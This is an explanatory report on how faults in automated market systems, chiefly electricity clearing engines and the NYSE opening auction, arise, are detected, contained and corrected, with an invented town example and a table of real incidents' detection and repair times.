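# Monitoring, rollback and incident reporting for automated decision systems in live markets

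## What is an automated market system, and what counts as a fault in one?

An automated market system is software that does part of a market's work by rule, without a person approving each result. In many wholesale electricity markets, such software sets new prices every five minutes and sends power stations their output instructions. On stock exchanges it matches buyers with sellers, and some cities use it to assign children to schools. An error in such a system takes effect immediately and affects many people at once, so the organisations involved in a market need ways to notice it, stop it, correct what they can and report it.

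Some of these systems run a market and others act in one. A clearing engine runs a market by taking bids, offers and limits and computing who buys, who sells and at what price. It belongs to the market operator, such as a grid operator or an exchange, which also settles the results. An allocation system similarly assigns scarce places or goods, with or without prices. Trading programs belong to market participants and submit orders to the operator's clearing engine. So do AI agents, which use an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as placing orders, without approval for each one.

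When a trading program has a bug, the clearing engine correctly processes the bad orders it produces, and the program's owner usually takes the first loss. A bug in the clearing engine gives every participant wrong prices. Most of them cannot work out the right price themselves because they do not see other participants' offers or the full state of the grid.

### How a clearing engine works

Electricity markets are the clearest example. The inputs are the generators' offers (an amount and a price), the demand to meet, and the physical state of the grid, including how much power each line can carry. Some values are measured live, while others, such as fuel costs, come from databases that people have to keep up to date.

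The engine then finds the cheapest way to meet demand. Penn State's *Locational Marginal Pricing* describes the simplest version for students, in which the operator accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until supply meets demand. The offer from the last plant needed, called the marginal plant, sets the price for everyone. Lines complicate this because they have limited capacity. Savitski (2019), in *LMPs for (Technically-Inclined) Dummies*, explains that local prices come from an optimisation that seeks the least-cost dispatch within the limits of generators and lines. If q is each plant's output and c its offer price, the engine minimises the sum of c × q, subject to total output equalling demand, no plant exceeding its offer and no line exceeding its limit. The price at a place is how much that minimum cost would rise if demand there rose by one megawatt. PJM (2020), the grid operator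 for much of the eastern United States, defines its "locational marginal price" in this way, so that each buyer pays the full marginal cost of delivering one more increment to the buyer's location.

Publication and settlement come next. ISO New England calculates one set of prices for each hour of the following day and another every five minutes during the day itself. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, runs its real-time market on an automatic timer at least every five minutes and sends instructions to power stations with the results, according to its *Price Validation and Corrections* (2025). Plants therefore act on a result before any analyst has had time to study it. The operator calculates the bills later by applying the prices to the quantities each party bought or sold.

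A stock exchange matches orders instead of minimising a cost. The US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the two modes of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) in *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026). The day starts with an opening auction in each share the exchange lists, followed by continuous trading, in which the exchange matches orders as they arrive. A share's first trade of the day normally sets the reference price for a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move beyond a set limit. A wrong opening price can therefore pause trading in that share on every exchange.

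### An invented example

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour. Remote power costs $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), but the line into town can carry only 80 MW. Inside the town, plant A offers 40 MW at $90 and plant B offers 40 MW at $300. All offers equal the plants' real costs. The engine should take 80 MW from outside and 20 MW from plant A, which makes A the marginal plant and $90 the town's price.

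Now suppose the software wrongly uses a limit of 50 MW for the line.

| | Correct limit (80 MW) | Wrong limit (50 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote power, $20 | 80 MW | 50 MW |
| Plant A, $90 | 20 MW | 40 MW |
| Plant B, $300 | 0 MW | 10 MW |
| Price in town | $90 | $300 |
| Town's bill for the hour | $9,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of production | $3,400 | $7,600 |

The town overpays by $21,000. Plant A receives $12,000 instead of $1,800, plant B receives $3,000 instead of nothing, and the remote plants lose a little business. The operator collects $14,000 instead of $5,600 in congestion revenue, which is the price gap between the two ends of the line multiplied by the flow. The operator can order repayment of the misallocated money if the rules allow, but repayment cannot recover the extra $4,200 of production cost, because plants A and B have already burned the fuel while cheaper power stood idle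 outside the town.

Nothing in the output looks broken. Demand is met, the sums balance, and $300 is a price that a tight evening could produce honestly.

Real grids have had the same trouble. During the first week of February 2026, ERCOT calculated certain transmission limits from the previous week's network model, which made some limits in its day-ahead market wrong (ERCOT, 2026). For an hour on 20 November 2025, its real-time engine applied a limit that it should have left out (ERCOT, *Real-Time Market Price Correction*, 2025). In July 2026, the California operator, CAISO, was correcting prices that reflected nonexistent congestion, which it blamed on a software defect (CAISO, 2026).

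### The test of a fault, and where faults come from

A fault is any system output that differs from what the market's rules require. *Procedures for Reserving and Correcting Erroneous Energy and Ancillary Services Prices*, from the New York grid operator NYISO, gives an unusually exact version of this test. A price stands if the operator calculated it according to the rules, took it from the right price-setting plant and posted it on time, so an otherwise correct price that is posted late counts as an error.

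Whether a system has a fault depends on whether it followed the rules, not on whether the outcome was good. An example comes from MISO, the grid operator for a band of states from the upper Midwest to Louisiana. MISO buys generating capacity in advance and uses software to estimate how much it needs, based on the risk of running short. The rules required MISO to use the peak hour of each day, but the software had used all hours since 2017. MISO put the effect on its 2025/26 auction at $280 million, the law firm Husch Blackwell reported. The market's independent monitor called the error unfortunate but maintained that the resulting prices were efficient, RTO Insider reported in *MISO IMM*. Even if the monitor is right about the prices, the error was a fault because the software did not follow the rules.

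CAISO's *Market Validation and Price Correction* (2026) lists three causes of faults: data input failure, hardware or software failure, and results inconsistent with the operator's tariff, its rulebook on file with the regulator. The last category is a catch-all. Sorting faults by origin divides them more finely and shows who can fix them.

The simplest kind of fault is a wrong input. ERCOT's *Stale values for Generation and Constraint Shift Factor Data* (2026) records that a slow database left the Texas engine computing with old generation data for ten minutes on 10 March 2026. ERCOT's *Incorrect Mitigated Offer Curves in the Real-Time Market* (2026) describes a longer fault, in which a missed update left fuel-cost figures out of date from 1 February to 1 March. Inputs can also be missing. CAISO (2026) had to correct prices across its whole system for the last half-hour of 16 January because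 a set of default bids was missing.

A coding defect is a mistake in the program itself. *NEM Dispatch Engine* (2022), by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), describes one. On 10 August 2022 AEMO installed an update that was supposed to make its dispatch engine solve faster without changing any result. The update had passed internal testing and an independent certification, but it contained a mistake. Where a limit depended on several sub-formulas, the engine evaluated only the first and used default values for the rest. One of the affected formulas calculates how much reserve the grid needs in case a large aluminium smelter suddenly disconnects. It includes a term for Tasmania, multiplied by four, that is normally close to zero. The default value for that term was 1,100, so the engine added 4,400 MW to the requirement. The grid could not supply that much reserve, and the price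 rose to the market's cap of $15,500 per MWh. Other defaults made the engine calculate as if no conventional generators were running in Queensland, and it cut back wind and solar farms there.

A wrong setting is a bad value in a correct program. An engineer in the invented town typing 50 instead of 80 would be an example. AEMO's default of 1,100 comes close, but it did no harm until the coding defect brought it into use. AEMO has since revised its defaults to reasonable worst-case values. On 24 August 2015, the stock exchange NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of NYSE, applied price limits to its reopening auctions that were not in its rules. The SEC alleged that these limits led to additional trading pauses, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling. Calling this a wrong setting rather than a deliberate choice without a rule behind it is partly a matter of labels.

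Faults can also come from operators' decisions. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, ERCOT set the price at its maximum of $9,000 per MWh, which was standard practice in an emergency. According to *Texas watchdog says grid operator made $16-billion error* (Los Angeles Times, 2021), the state's market monitor concluded that ERCOT had kept the price there days longer than necessary and recommended reversing $16 billion in charges. Most misjudgements are far smaller. In May 2015, AEMO wrongly concluded that an equipment outage at a substation needed no special limit in the engine. It discovered the mistake just before the outage was due to begin, and later judged that the market's results would have been much the same without it.

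Finally, two systems can run at once when only one should. On the evening of 23 January 2023, NYSE staff switched on the exchange's backup trading system for maintenance. Afterwards, they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off. The backup stayed on and sent out quotes with a price of zero for 2,824 securities. These quotes went through the industry's shared data feed and back to NYSE, where they marked the opening auctions for those securities as already done. During the night, staff discovered that the backup was still running and shut it down, but the auctions were still marked as done. At 9:30 the next morning, the main system skipped them and went straight to continuous trading. This is the SEC's account, and NYSE settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

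As the Australian and New York cases show, one incident can have several origins. Faults also differ in visibility. Operators quickly notice when an engine crashes, because it produces no result, but a plausible wrong price is much harder to see. CAISO counts crashes as market disruptions, most of which are application failures. Its *Market Software Metrics* (2026) lists 27 disruptions for March 2026, three of them from the installation of a software patch on a single day.

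### Bad rules correctly carried out

On 25 June 2024 the European power exchange EPEX SPOT had a fault when an upgrade made its auction system unavailable to customers. By 13:05 the exchange had run out of time to join the common European auction for the next day's power. It followed the written procedure and held separate auctions for its own customers. These had no access to cross-border lines, all of which were available to the common auction, and the two sets of prices differed sharply in Germany, Austria and France. EPEX SPOT's *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024) maintains that the exchange's prices followed the rules and matched the orders it had received.

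If so, the outage was a fault but the prices were not. Restoring an earlier version of the software would not have changed the prices, because the software did what the procedure required. The remedy is to change the procedure, and MNI reported that the exchange's council later evaluated proposals for a better fallback. The exchange has an interest in this reading, because it need not correct prices that followed the rules.

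### Operators, monitors, regulators and participants

Someone has to decide whether an incident counts as a fault, and the parties to a market often disagree. The operator runs the engine and usually makes the first check of its own results. An independent market monitor, outside the operator's management, also checks the results and reports to a regulator. Potomac Economics' *ERCOT Wholesale Electricity Market Monthly Report* (2026), for instance, goes to the Public Utility Commission of Texas. The regulator approves the rules and can order changes. The participants are the generators, retailers, traders and large customers whose money is at stake.

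MISO disclosed the error in August 2025 and began adjusting payments. Participants with surplus capacity at the time of the auction would pay, and those who had been short would receive a credit. Several power producers complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Potomac Economics, MISO's market monitor, also asked FERC to reverse the adjustments, arguing that they penalised decisions made in good faith. Utility Dive reported that the Illinois attorney general's office and a group of customers took MISO's side. The dispute was over who should bear the cost of correcting the error, and no party denied that the software was wrong.

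### Three measures of time

The harm from a fault depends heavily on how long it lasts, so it helps to measure three intervals separately. Detection time runs from the fault's first effect to the moment someone recognises it. Containment time runs from detection until no further wrong results occur. Repair time also starts at detection but ends when a corrected system is in service.

In the Australian case, the faulty update was installed at 11:30. AEMO's staff saw strange results soon afterwards but needed about 40 minutes to identify the software as the probable cause, and they had restored the old version by 12:35. Detection therefore took roughly 40 minutes and containment roughly 25. If detection is counted as ending at the first sign of trouble, detection time is shorter and containment time is longer, but the total is the same. Repair took no longer than containment because the old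 version gave correct prices.

Operators often stop a fault's effects and fix its cause at different times. ERCOT introduced a temporary workaround for its outdated network model on 6 February 2026. The workaround corrected the calculations for 8 February onwards, and ERCOT installed the permanent fix on 11 February.

Detection time is counted from the first wrong market result, even if the cause arose earlier. At NYSE, the mistaken shutdown happened the evening before, the first wrong result came at 9:30, and staff learned of the missing auctions at about 10:09, so detection time was about 39 minutes.

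A fault with the Australian timings would cause buyers in the invented town to overpay by $22,750, including $14,000 before anyone knew what was wrong.

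## How do operators and independent monitors find faults?

An operator can find faults sooner by checking results at several stages. Software tests each result before it goes out, staff review the day's results afterwards, and an outside monitor may study them for months. Participants and neighbouring operators find some of the faults that get past all these checks.

### Automatic checks before publication

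PJM calls its automatic tests "output consistency checks". *Price Verification Education and Proposal* (Shah, 2020) describes them as they stood in February 2020. PJM used one program to work out the dispatch and another to calculate prices. Every time the pricing program ran, the checks compared its output with fixed limits.

| Value | Lowest accepted | Highest accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price at any place | −$2,000 | $6,000 |
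| Price of synchronised reserve | $0 | $1,701 |
| Price of primary reserve | $0 | $851 |
| Price of regulation | $0 | $6,000 |
| Share of the price due to line losses | −30% | 45% |

Reserve is capacity that plants hold ready in case supply suddenly drops, and regulation is the constant fine adjustment of output. The checks also compared the two programs' prices for energy and reserves, which could differ by no more than one cent. PJM set the limits based on past prices and could change them at its discretion.

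Checks like these catch gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or a failed data transfer between the two programs. They would miss the false $300 price in the invented town, which is far below $6,000. Comparing the two programs would not reveal the error if both used the wrong line limit. Narrower price limits would catch more faults but would also block more genuine high prices during shortages. In the Australian fault of August 2022, the price rose to the market's legal cap, so any limit that allowed all lawful prices would have allowed that one.

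The operator must also decide how to handle a result that fails. In 2020 PJM posted no price for that interval, and staff investigated later. Shah proposed posting every price and marking those outside the limits as subject to review. Withholding a price keeps traders and large customers from acting on a wrong figure, but it leaves them without a price, possibly while the grid is short of power. A factory that could cut its consumption most needs to see the price when it is genuinely above $6,000. For that reason, marking the price seems better, provided that participants' software can read the mark. Neither option stops a faulty dispatch, because power stations may already be following their instructions.

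### The missing auctions at the New York Stock Exchange

An automatic check helps only if it tests the right thing and people act on it. NYSE had trouble with both on 24 January 2023, when it failed to run opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The cause, as described in the previous section, was a backup system left on after maintenance. The SEC order of March 2026 describes in detail how the exchange's staff searched for the fault.

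The first warning came at about 11 p.m. the night before, when an automated check of the backup system failed. It failed both because the hardware maintenance was unfinished and because the system was still running. Staff knew about the maintenance and assumed it was the only reason. They manually marked the failed check as resolved without investigating it fully or asking a supervisor.

A second warning had more effect. The main and backup systems were both sending out numbered streams of market data, and the numbers were out of sequence. The resulting alerts led staff to the backup system, which they shut down at 1:48 a.m. They also restarted the main system, and by about 3:33 they believed they had dealt with everything. But the false record of completed auctions had survived the restart, because a separate NYSE program that collects market data had passed it back to the main system.

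At 9:30 NYSE's monitoring showed whether each security had moved from "pre-open" to "open", but not whether an auction had taken place, and the exchange had no procedure for checking. Price swings almost immediately paused trading in 84 securities. Staff confirmed that quotes had stayed at the price limits long enough to trigger the pauses, but did not discover why the limits were so far from the market. At 9:48 NYSE published a market update that read "STATUS: NORMAL". When an SEC representative called two minutes later, NYSE attributed the pauses to a client's quotes.

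Staff found the first missing auctions at about 10:09, while still investigating the pauses. At 10:53, 83 minutes after the opening, they knew that the problem went beyond the 84 paused securities but not how far. The SEC found that NYSE had violated its own rule on opening auctions and the requirement for written procedures to monitor critical systems, and imposed a $9 million penalty.

NYSE has since added monitoring that confirms each auction has run. Staff now need a second person's approval to mark a failed check as successful, and a separate check at start-up confirms that the backup system is off. The main system also keeps its own record of completed auctions instead of inferring it from market data. The auction monitoring would probably have shortened the search the most. An "open" status meant only that the software had moved to its next stage, not that the auction required by the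 exchange's rule had run. Checking for the auction itself could have given staff the full list of affected securities soon after 9:30.

### Review against written criteria

People who review results after publication have more time than an automatic check, but they need to know what counts as an error. At PJM in 2020, staff verified prices during and after each day and could rerun the pricing program to correct problems. They aimed to post the verified prices by 10:30 a.m. the next business day.

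New York's reviewers apply the written three-part test described earlier. NYISO's rules distinguish calculation mistakes from mistakes in choosing the marginal plant. Suppose the invented town's software has the correct line limit, so the marginal plant is plant A, which offered $90. A published price of $95 would be a calculation error, whereas a price of $300 would come from wrongly choosing plant B.

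A written test protects participants because it bars the operator from leaving a wrong price alone to avoid embarrassment or "correcting" a valid price because many people dislike it. NYISO must also give notice of a possible error by 17:00 the next day for a real-time price, and before the day it applies to begins for a day-ahead price. It then has three days to correct the price. If it misses these deadlines, the price stands unless FERC or a court orders otherwise.

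This gives participants certainty, but it usually leaves a fault found in the second week uncorrected. NYISO must list such late discoveries in its quarterly reports, so outsiders have at least a partial count of the faults the daily review missed.

On 8 October 2025, a software defect stopped ERCOT's dispatch engine from running for the intervals from 08:05 to 08:40. ERCOT's *Price Correction due to SCED Failure* (2025) traces the failure to an offer with empty values where the software expected fuel percentages. Anyone watching the engine could see that results had stopped arriving. On 12 October, another defect caused the engine to produce erroneous results for a single interval, 08:20. The engine still produced a result for every interval, so someone had to work out that one was wrong. According to ERCOT's *Price Correction Due to Incorrect SCED Solution* (2025), the operator analysed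 the effect on prices and found it large enough to meet its criteria for a correction.

Daily review is least effective at finding a fault that is already present when the review begins. Husch Blackwell's *MISO to Adjust Settlement Statements for the 2025/26 Planning Resource Auction* (2025) dates MISO's capacity error to 2017, eight years before MISO announced it. Comparing the output with previous years would have shown nothing unusual, so someone had to compare the rule with the code to find the error.

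### Does the result fit its own inputs?

A more mathematical check tests whether a solution is feasible, meaning that it respects all the limits given to the engine, and whether its prices match the offers. For the prices, let x be a plant's output, m the amount it offered, c its offer price and p the price at its location. In a simple least-cost market, three conditions hold:

- If the plant runs at part of its offer (0 < x < m), then c = p.
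- If it runs at its full offer (x = m), then c is no higher than p.
- If it does not run (x = 0), then c is no lower than p.

Prices at the two ends of a line may differ only if the line is full, and the higher price must be at the receiving end. A solution that passes all these tests is a least-cost solution for the given inputs. Testing a solution is much easier than finding one, because each test is a simple comparison.

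Suppose the engine in the invented town uses the correct limit of 80 MW and gets the dispatch right, but publishes a price of $300. Plant A is running at 20 MW out of 40, so its offer should equal the price. Its offer is $90, so the check fails. With the original fault, the wrong limit of 50 MW, Plant A runs at full output with an offer below $300, and Plant B runs at 10 MW out of 40 with an offer of $300. Both offers are consistent with the price. The line carries 50 MW, the most the software allows, so the price gap is legitimate too. Every test passes, although the town is paying more than three times the right price.

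The check therefore finds errors in the calculation but not in the data behind it. To catch the wrong limit, someone has to compare it with a record of the line's capacity kept outside the engine. The check would have caught the Australian coding defect only if it recalculated the reserve requirement from the full formula, which would have exposed the extra 4,400 MW. A check that used the engine's inflated requirement would have found a consistent solution. In actual markets, something other than the marginal plant sometimes sets the price, as NYISO's rules acknowledge, and the checking program has to include all of these exceptions.

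Bad data can persist for a long time when the calculations that use it are correct. PJM and MISO jointly manage congestion on lines that both their markets affect, and they pay each other according to agreed shares. Handlin (2023), in *2021 Summer Merit Order Resettlement*, reports that a data file for summer 2021 had not been updated. The old file distorted the payments from 31 August to 18 November 2021. PJM (2024) put the total resettlement at $10.07 million across 24 flowgates, which are monitored sets of lines.

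Another operator's bad data can also cause a fault. PJM (2025) describes a case in which PJM used an incorrect picture of the network, which raised prices in MISO's market. MISO could not have found the cause by checking its own calculation, even if it had checked every step. The two operators based the resettlement on a congestion cost to MISO of $3.18 million.

### Statistical screens

Screens flag unusual patterns across many results. Market monitors developed the best-known ones to find companies that abuse market power. Potomac Economics' *2017 State of the Market Report for the MISO Electricity Markets* (2018) reports two of them. The price-cost mark-up compares a simulation using plants' actual offers with one using competitive offers. A large difference suggests that sellers are pushing up prices. The output gap measures power that plants could have sold profitably at the market price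 but did not offer or produce. In 2017 the mark-up was effectively zero and the output gap averaged 0.11 percent of demand, so the monitor judged the market competitive.

Neither measure would reveal the fault in the invented town, because the fault is in the software and not in how the sellers behaved. Plants A and B offered at their real costs, so the mark-up is zero. No plant is holding back power that it could sell profitably at its local price, so the output gap is also zero.

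Screening congestion costs has worked better for finding operators' errors. In its report on 2016, Potomac identified heavy congestion on lines that MISO and PJM should probably have managed together but had not. The search for a reason revealed that PJM had never put in place a test it was supposed to run (Patton, 2017, *IMM Quarterly Report*). MISO's own staff found a second PJM error in September 2017 while reviewing congestion results. In both cases, high costs led people to examine the process behind them.

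A screen compares data with a baseline of what is normal, and a long-standing fault can become part of that baseline. The error that MISO's staff found had been in PJM's calculations since 2009, so comparing one year with the next would not have exposed it.

### What makes a monitor independent

The operator's staff usually know its systems best, but finding a fault may embarrass their employer and cost it money. An outside monitor has less reason to ignore faults. FERC's Order 719 of 2008 set the main conditions for monitoring in markets under its authority. The operator must give its monitor the data, staff and resources it needs. The monitor generally answers to the operator's board rather than to the managers whose decisions it examines. It must tell FERC's enforcement staff if it suspects misconduct by a participant or the operator. Ethics rules also bar the monitor's employees from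 having a financial interest in the participants.

The operator normally hires the monitor and pays its fees, which it recovers from the market's participants. This could compromise the monitor's independence, but other people also receive its findings, which makes them harder for the operator to suppress. PJM's monitor is a separate company, and Monitoring Analytics (2018) addresses its work to FERC, the states and market participants as well as to PJM. In Texas, the monitor publicly criticised ERCOT's pricing during the 2021 freeze.

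Potomac Economics monitored markets for MISO, NYISO and ISO New England, and compared them with PJM in a formal complaint to FERC about a PJM rule for power plants outside PJM's territory (Potomac Economics, 2017). None of the three markets had such a rule, and the firm knew of no problems caused by its absence. In autumn 2017, the firm was also meeting with FERC every week. Patton reports that during that quarter it referred two cases of inaccurate offers for investigation and gave several notices of possible rule violations.

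The 2018 report describes Potomac's work at MISO as looking for market power and manipulation, identifying flaws in the market's design and recommending improvements. That description does not include checking the operator's code. An independent monitor with good data may find a software fault during other work, but no one should rely on that.

### Rerunning the engine: MISO's error of autumn 2025

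The most powerful check is to recalculate the market's results with independently written software, which can expose a coding error because it is unlikely to contain the same one. If someone suspects a particular input, rerunning the calculation with the corrected value shows what the prices should have been. In the invented town, changing the line limit from 50 to 80 MW lowers the price from $300 to $90. But if the monitor copies the wrong limit from the operator's database, its rerun will also produce $300.

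Potomac has its own simulation of MISO's market, which it used in autumn 2025 after an error in transmission loading relief (TLR), an older procedure for overloaded lines. Under TLR, the organisation responsible for a line can direct others to change their plants' output or send less power across the grid (Potomac Economics, 2020). When a neighbour requests relief, MISO adds a limit to its dispatch engine, which then shifts production away from plants that load the line and towards plants that relieve it. A wrong limit can therefore change output and prices over a very large area.

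Milton (2026), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, told a committee of MISO's board that Potomac had identified an issue with the TLR process in September 2025. MISO then found that the issue had affected limits in the market on eight days. The effects were largest on 9 October, when the error caused MISO to curtail up to 6 gigawatts (GW) of wind power in market hour 12, compared with an average curtailment of 0.46 GW that autumn.

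Potomac and MISO used the simulation to work out appropriate prices for that hour and the other affected periods. The price at the border with PJM fell from $137.51 per MWh in the original results to $32.11 in the simulation, and the price at the border with Ontario fell from $147.01 to $34.87.

A nuclear unit and a coal unit in the south of MISO's territory, with a combined capacity of 1,400 MW, also failed in the same hour as the error. Anyone looking only at the high prices could have blamed the lost plants. A simulation can separate the two causes by correcting only the TLR limit and keeping the plants out of service. The simulated prices are still estimates, because importers and plant owners had reacted to the original prices and might have acted differently if those prices had been right.

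Milton reports that MISO "repriced the market under its Continuing Error provisions in 19 hours". This most likely means that MISO changed the prices for 19 hours of trading, rather than that the work took 19 hours. The repricing covered 9 October, so it cannot have ended 19 hours after a discovery made in September. The surrounding text also deals with individual market hours, and 19 affected hours over eight days is a plausible count. Milton does not define the figure, so this is an inference.

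The sequence of dates is also odd, since the worst effects came at least nine days after the discovery, if both dates are correct. This may be because a TLR limit is active only when a neighbour has asked for relief. A fault in the process could then have no effect for days and return with the next request, and the eight affected days need not have been consecutive. MISO may also have understood the full extent of the problem only after 9 October. If the September finding counts as detection, the delay was in containing the fault.

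Milton does not explain how Potomac first noticed the issue. The simulation's documented role was to measure the damage and supply better prices, so the case is stronger evidence that reruns help assess faults than that they help discover them. The same report mentions another software issue, which Potomac found when it examined a transmission emergency on 16 September. That issue had caused reserve shortages, and no fix was available. Potomac recommends using reruns whenever repricing is warranted, though it also argues that repricing a whole market is itself harmful.

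### When the parties disagree on the cost

People agreed that the two PJM errors of 2017 had occurred but disputed how much they mattered. The first concerned transmission loading relief (TLR). When a neighbour asked for relief, PJM received credit for relief that its own plants were already providing. Since 2009, PJM had miscalculated this credit for plants with only a small effect on the overloaded line. The mistake reduced the relief that PJM had to provide and increased the amount asked of MISO and others.

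The second error was the missing test, which should have identified lines that PJM's plants affected given the current state of the network, including any lines out of service. Without it, MISO had to manage congestion on some of these lines alone. Patton, who headed Potomac's work at MISO, believed the omission violated PJM's rules.

He reported that requests for relief on a single line in the Tennessee Valley raised the cost of serving MISO's customers by $36 million over three days in September 2017, and that PJM's miscalculation had made the effect significantly worse. He also reported that MISO had $355 million of congestion from January 2016 to November 2017 on lines that it should probably have managed jointly with PJM. RTO Insider's *MISO Board, Monitor Seek Response to PJM M2M Missteps* (2017) reported that MISO's board learned of the two errors in December 2017. RTO Insider's *MISO,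 PJM Downplay M2M Error Impacts* (2018) reported that in June 2018 both operators disputed the monitor's claim that the errors had cost MISO millions.

Neither the monitor's total nor the operators' denial is a reliable measure of the damage. The $36 million is the effect of all the relief requests, and some of that cost would have arisen even if PJM had calculated its credit correctly. The $355 million is the value of congestion on the affected lines, which joint management would have reduced but not eliminated. Patton himself noted that the missing test did not cause all of it. Finding the actual loss would require rerunning almost two years of both markets with the errors removed, including PJM's response. But the operators had reasons to prefer a low estimate, since PJM had made the errors and MISO had to keep working with PJM every day.

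### Complaints from participants

Participants watch prices closely because their own money is at stake. They can notice a price that makes no sense for a plant or contract they know well. They can also complain to the regulator, a right that NYISO's rules expressly preserve.

However, complaints reveal only some faults. In the invented town, plant A takes in an extra $10,200 from the wrong limit and has little reason to object. The buyers do have reason to object, but they can't tell that $300 is wrong. A fault that spreads a small loss over many customers may produce no complaints.

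Participants also complain about corrections. Mondaq's *FERC Largely Rejects Complaint Alleging PJM Improperly Adjusted Market Prices* describes a complaint by the company Monterey after PJM changed prices following two transmission outages. For the first outage, Monterey asked FERC to restore the prices PJM had originally verified as final. FERC declined because the evidence supported the correction and restoring a price known to be wrong would have been absurd. For the second, FERC held that PJM could correct its initial real-time prices before making them official. Although FERC largely rejected the complaint, it was useful because it brought PJM's verification process before a regulator.

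### When the monitoring tool itself fails

Stock exchanges and brokers use surveillance software to search orders and trades for signs of abuse such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and intends to cancel them before they are filled. Clancy reported in *Month-long power glitch hits key Apac trade surveillance tool* (29 September 2026) that a power problem had disrupted a Nasdaq surveillance tool in the Asia-Pacific region for a month. Nasdaq had restored the alerts, but users said the testing and calibration tools were still disrupted.

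Calibration tools matter because alerts depend on a threshold. If it is too low, staff get too many false alarms, and if it is too high, they miss real abuse. Users normally test a threshold on past trading before relying on it. If the calibration tools fail while alerts still work, a firm can keep watching the market but has difficulty checking whether its settings still suit current conditions.

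A complete loss of alerts is more dangerous if nobody notices it, and it can go unnoticed because a working tool also shows no alerts when there is nothing to report. An operator can check that the tool is working by regularly feeding it an artificial case that should trigger an alert. If no alert appears, staff know they need to monitor the market another way until the tool is fixed.

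## How long do faults last before they are found and repaired?

Documented faults have lasted from two minutes to eight years. A system that stops working usually gets attention at once, but a believable wrong number can stay in use until someone has a reason to check it.

### Faults that staff noticed within minutes

On the evening of 20 August 2024, ERCOT was using 2,000 MW of reserve and tried to return 500 MW of it to standby. A software defect returned all of it. According to ERCOT's *Potential Price Correction* (2024), a notice of 28 August, the dispatch engine raised the price from about $850 per MWh before the command to $5,001 at 20:30:02. Operators put the reserve back into use 46 seconds later, and the dispatch run at 20:32:00 lowered the price to $285. They could find the cause quickly because they had just given the command. Removing the defect took longer. GridMonitor's *Meeting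 Summary*, which covers the board committee that reviewed the case, dates the fix to 28 August and reports 37 affected market participants.

On 7 October 2025, the Texas engine failed at midnight because of a defect in how it processed one plant's offer. According to ERCOT, it ran successfully again at 00:28.

### Faults that looked like normal results

AEMO also runs the market in Western Australia, where the engine uses an estimate of small-scale solar output to calculate how much reserve the grid needs. AEMO's *Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2024) describes how an IT problem froze this estimate at 1,906.3 MW from 13:20 on 18 September 2024 until 08:50 on 24 September. The engine used the frozen estimate for 1,675 intervals in a row, and AEMO later judged the prices in 992 of them to be clearly wrong. The figure may have been reasonable for early afternoon, but a rule that solar output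 must be zero after dark would have exposed the fault on the first evening. AEMO has since made the estimate more visible to its control room.

PJM had a longer fault after it redesigned its market for regulation on 1 October 2025. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) explains that the new engine wrongly treated a plant that provided regulation in one half-hour as unable to change its output in the next. The engine therefore dropped many coal and gas plants after a single half-hour, and the loss of supply pushed up the price. The daily price averaged $166 per MW until PJM installed a fix on 23 October, and $77 for the rest of the month.

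The redesign was supposed to raise prices somewhat, because the new price included earnings that plants gave up in the energy market. A high price was therefore weaker evidence of an error than it would have been in September. Plants received $60.1 million for regulation in October and $30.7 million in November, which suggests that the fault cost buyers about $29 million. The estimate is rough because other conditions also changed between the two months.

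Some defects do harm only in certain conditions. Power plants constantly report their output to the grid operator, ERCOT, whose software is supposed to use the last good reading when a new one looks unreliable. ERCOT's *Potential Price Correction* (2024), a notice of 11 September, explains that a defect introduced in November 2023 made the software use much older readings instead. On the morning of 5 September 2024, the readings from several plants became unreliable at the same time, and the price jumped from $21 to $199 for about five minutes. ERCOT investigated, found the defect and fixed it on 11 September.

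The defect had affected prices before the spike. ERCOT (2025) reported that its board had approved price corrections for certain days from 12 August to 11 September 2024. The errors probably began before 12 August. ERCOT's board can review prices only if ERCOT notifies participants within 30 days of the affected day, and 12 August was exactly 30 days before the notice. Any wrong prices from the previous nine months were too old to correct.

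Staff can also notice a problem and wrongly believe they have solved it. On 14 October 2025, ERCOT's control room staff saw an abnormal spike in a demand forecast from an outside source and decided to switch to an internal forecast. ERCOT's *Potential Price Correction* (2025) reports that a bug stopped the switch from working, so the spike entered the dispatch calculation and raised prices from 20:10 to 20:15. ERCOT did not identify the failed switch until 23 October, nine days after the wrong prices had ended.

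### Detection and repair times compared

On 9 August 2024, the Texas grid operator ERCOT entered a wrong date in a plant's registration, which removed the plant from dispatch. ERCOT corrected the date at about 13:00 the next day. The Star's *Texas grid operator made $16bil price error during winter storm, watchdog says* (2021) reports the monitor's finding that ERCOT had kept its disputed emergency price too high for more than a day after widespread outages ended on 17 February 2021.

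In the table, "within" marks an upper limit, which is often all that the published times allow. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Fault | First effect | Detection time | Containment time | Repair time | Found by | Cost or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, reserve recall | 20 Aug 2024 | Under 1 min | About 1 min | 8 days | Control room | 37 participants affected |
| Texas, engine failure | 7 Oct 2025 | Within 28 min | Within 28 min | — | Operator | — |
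| NYSE, missing auctions | 24 Jan 2023 | 39 min | — | — | Exchange staff | $9 million penalty |
| Australia, faulty update | 10 Aug 2022 | 40 min | 25 min | 25 min | Operator | Price reached legal cap |
| Texas, plant registration | 9 Aug 2024 | Within 37 hours | Within 37 hours | Within 37 hours | Operator | — |
| Western Australia, frozen solar estimate | 18 Sep 2024 | Within 6 days | Within 6 days | — | Operator | 992 intervals with wrong prices |
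| Texas, failed forecast switch | 14 Oct 2025 | 9 days | Already over | — | Operator | Up to $140,107 for one party |
| Texas, emergency price | 17 Feb 2021 | Within 17 days | Already over | — | Monitor | $16 billion, by the monitor's estimate |
| PJM, regulation market | 1 Oct 2025 | Within 22 days | Within 22 days | Within 22 days | — | Roughly $29 million |
| Texas, old plant readings | By 25 Aug 2024 | 11 days to 10 months | Within 6 days | Within 6 days | Operator | — |
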